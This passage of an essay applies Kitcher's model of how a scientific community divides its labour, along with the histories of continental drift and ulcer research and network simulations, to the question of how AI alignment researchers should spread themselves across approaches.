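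Kitcher assumes that each person added to a method raises its chance of success by less than the person before. If *n* people use a method, its chance of success is *P*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *P* is its chance with unlimited effort and *k* determines how quickly the chance rises as people are added. Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05, and *P* is 50 percent for photographs and 25 percent for models. If everyone uses photographs, the group's chance is just under 50 percent. Kitcher also assumes that at most one method can succeed, so the two methods' chances add up when the group divides. The best division puts 57 people on photographs and 43 on models, which gives the group a 69 percent chance. With only ten chemists, however, all of them should use photographs.

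People could divide the work this way without deceiving themselves. A chemist might agree that photographs are more promising and still build models because too few others are doing so. Kitcher thinks this makes sense for someone who cares about what the community achieves, but real scientists may need another motive. Some want a prize, which they are more likely to win with a less crowded method. In the example, if everyone using the successful method had an equal chance at the prize, about 72 chemists would settle on photographs and 28 on models. The group's chance of success would then be 67 percent, close to the best possible.

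Others are simply stubborn. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for this, even if du Toit was unreasonable to persist. A theorist who overestimates her chances of solving alignment might similarly help the field by continuing when a more realistic person would leave.

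Some approaches need several people before they produce anything, so one stubborn person may not be enough. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole group to a neglected method may succeed where one person who switched alone would fail. This gives funders a reason to support a team working on a neglected theory instead of dividing the same money among people with unrelated ideas.

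Kitcher's example is a limited guide to alignment because his chemists can recognise the right answer when they find it. If several groups proposed different ways to align superintelligence and nobody could tell which one worked, a wider range of approaches would give developers more chances to choose badly. The groups would also need people who could check the proposals.

Research on stomach ulcers is an example of a group abandoning an approach too soon. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. His staining technique didn't show the relevant bacterium well, but most researchers believed him and concentrated on stomach acid. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, reported success in treating ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, but he couldn't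 get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria were the main cause, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

Philosophers of science have simulated this kind of mistake. In the simulations, each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently looks better, and learns from her own results and those of her contacts. When everyone sees everyone else's results, an unlucky early run can lead the whole group to abandon the better method, and the group then stops producing the evidence that would show it was better. Groups whose members saw fewer results chose the better method more often. So did well-connected groups whose members began with very firm opinions, because it took a lot of evidence to change their minds.

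In simulations, scientists who were both poorly connected and very stubborn often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds of experiments. A group needs disagreement to last long enough for its members to test both methods, but then to end. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* notes that mechanisms that keep scientists' practices diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. The size of these effects depends on the details of the simulation, in which the two methods were almost equally good, so it doesn't show how stubborn AI safety researchers should be.

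Opposed biases can therefore improve how a field divides its work without making its beliefs accurate. If 80 empirical researchers underestimate *q* by ten percentage points and 20 theorists overestimate it by ten, the average estimate will be six points too low. Averaging within each group and then averaging the two results would remove the error in this example, but only because the two biases are the same size. It would not correct an error that both groups share, such as overestimating how quickly developers would notice a failure.

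The biases can also persist if each group discounts everything the other says. Experimenters might dismiss every argument about superintelligence as untestable, while theorists dismiss every reassuring experiment as irrelevant to stronger systems. Both approaches would survive, which is good while nobody knows which is better, but neither group would learn from the other's results. Medical researchers had several decades to correct their mistake about ulcers, but AI safety researchers may need to agree on which methods work before somebody builds a superintelligence.
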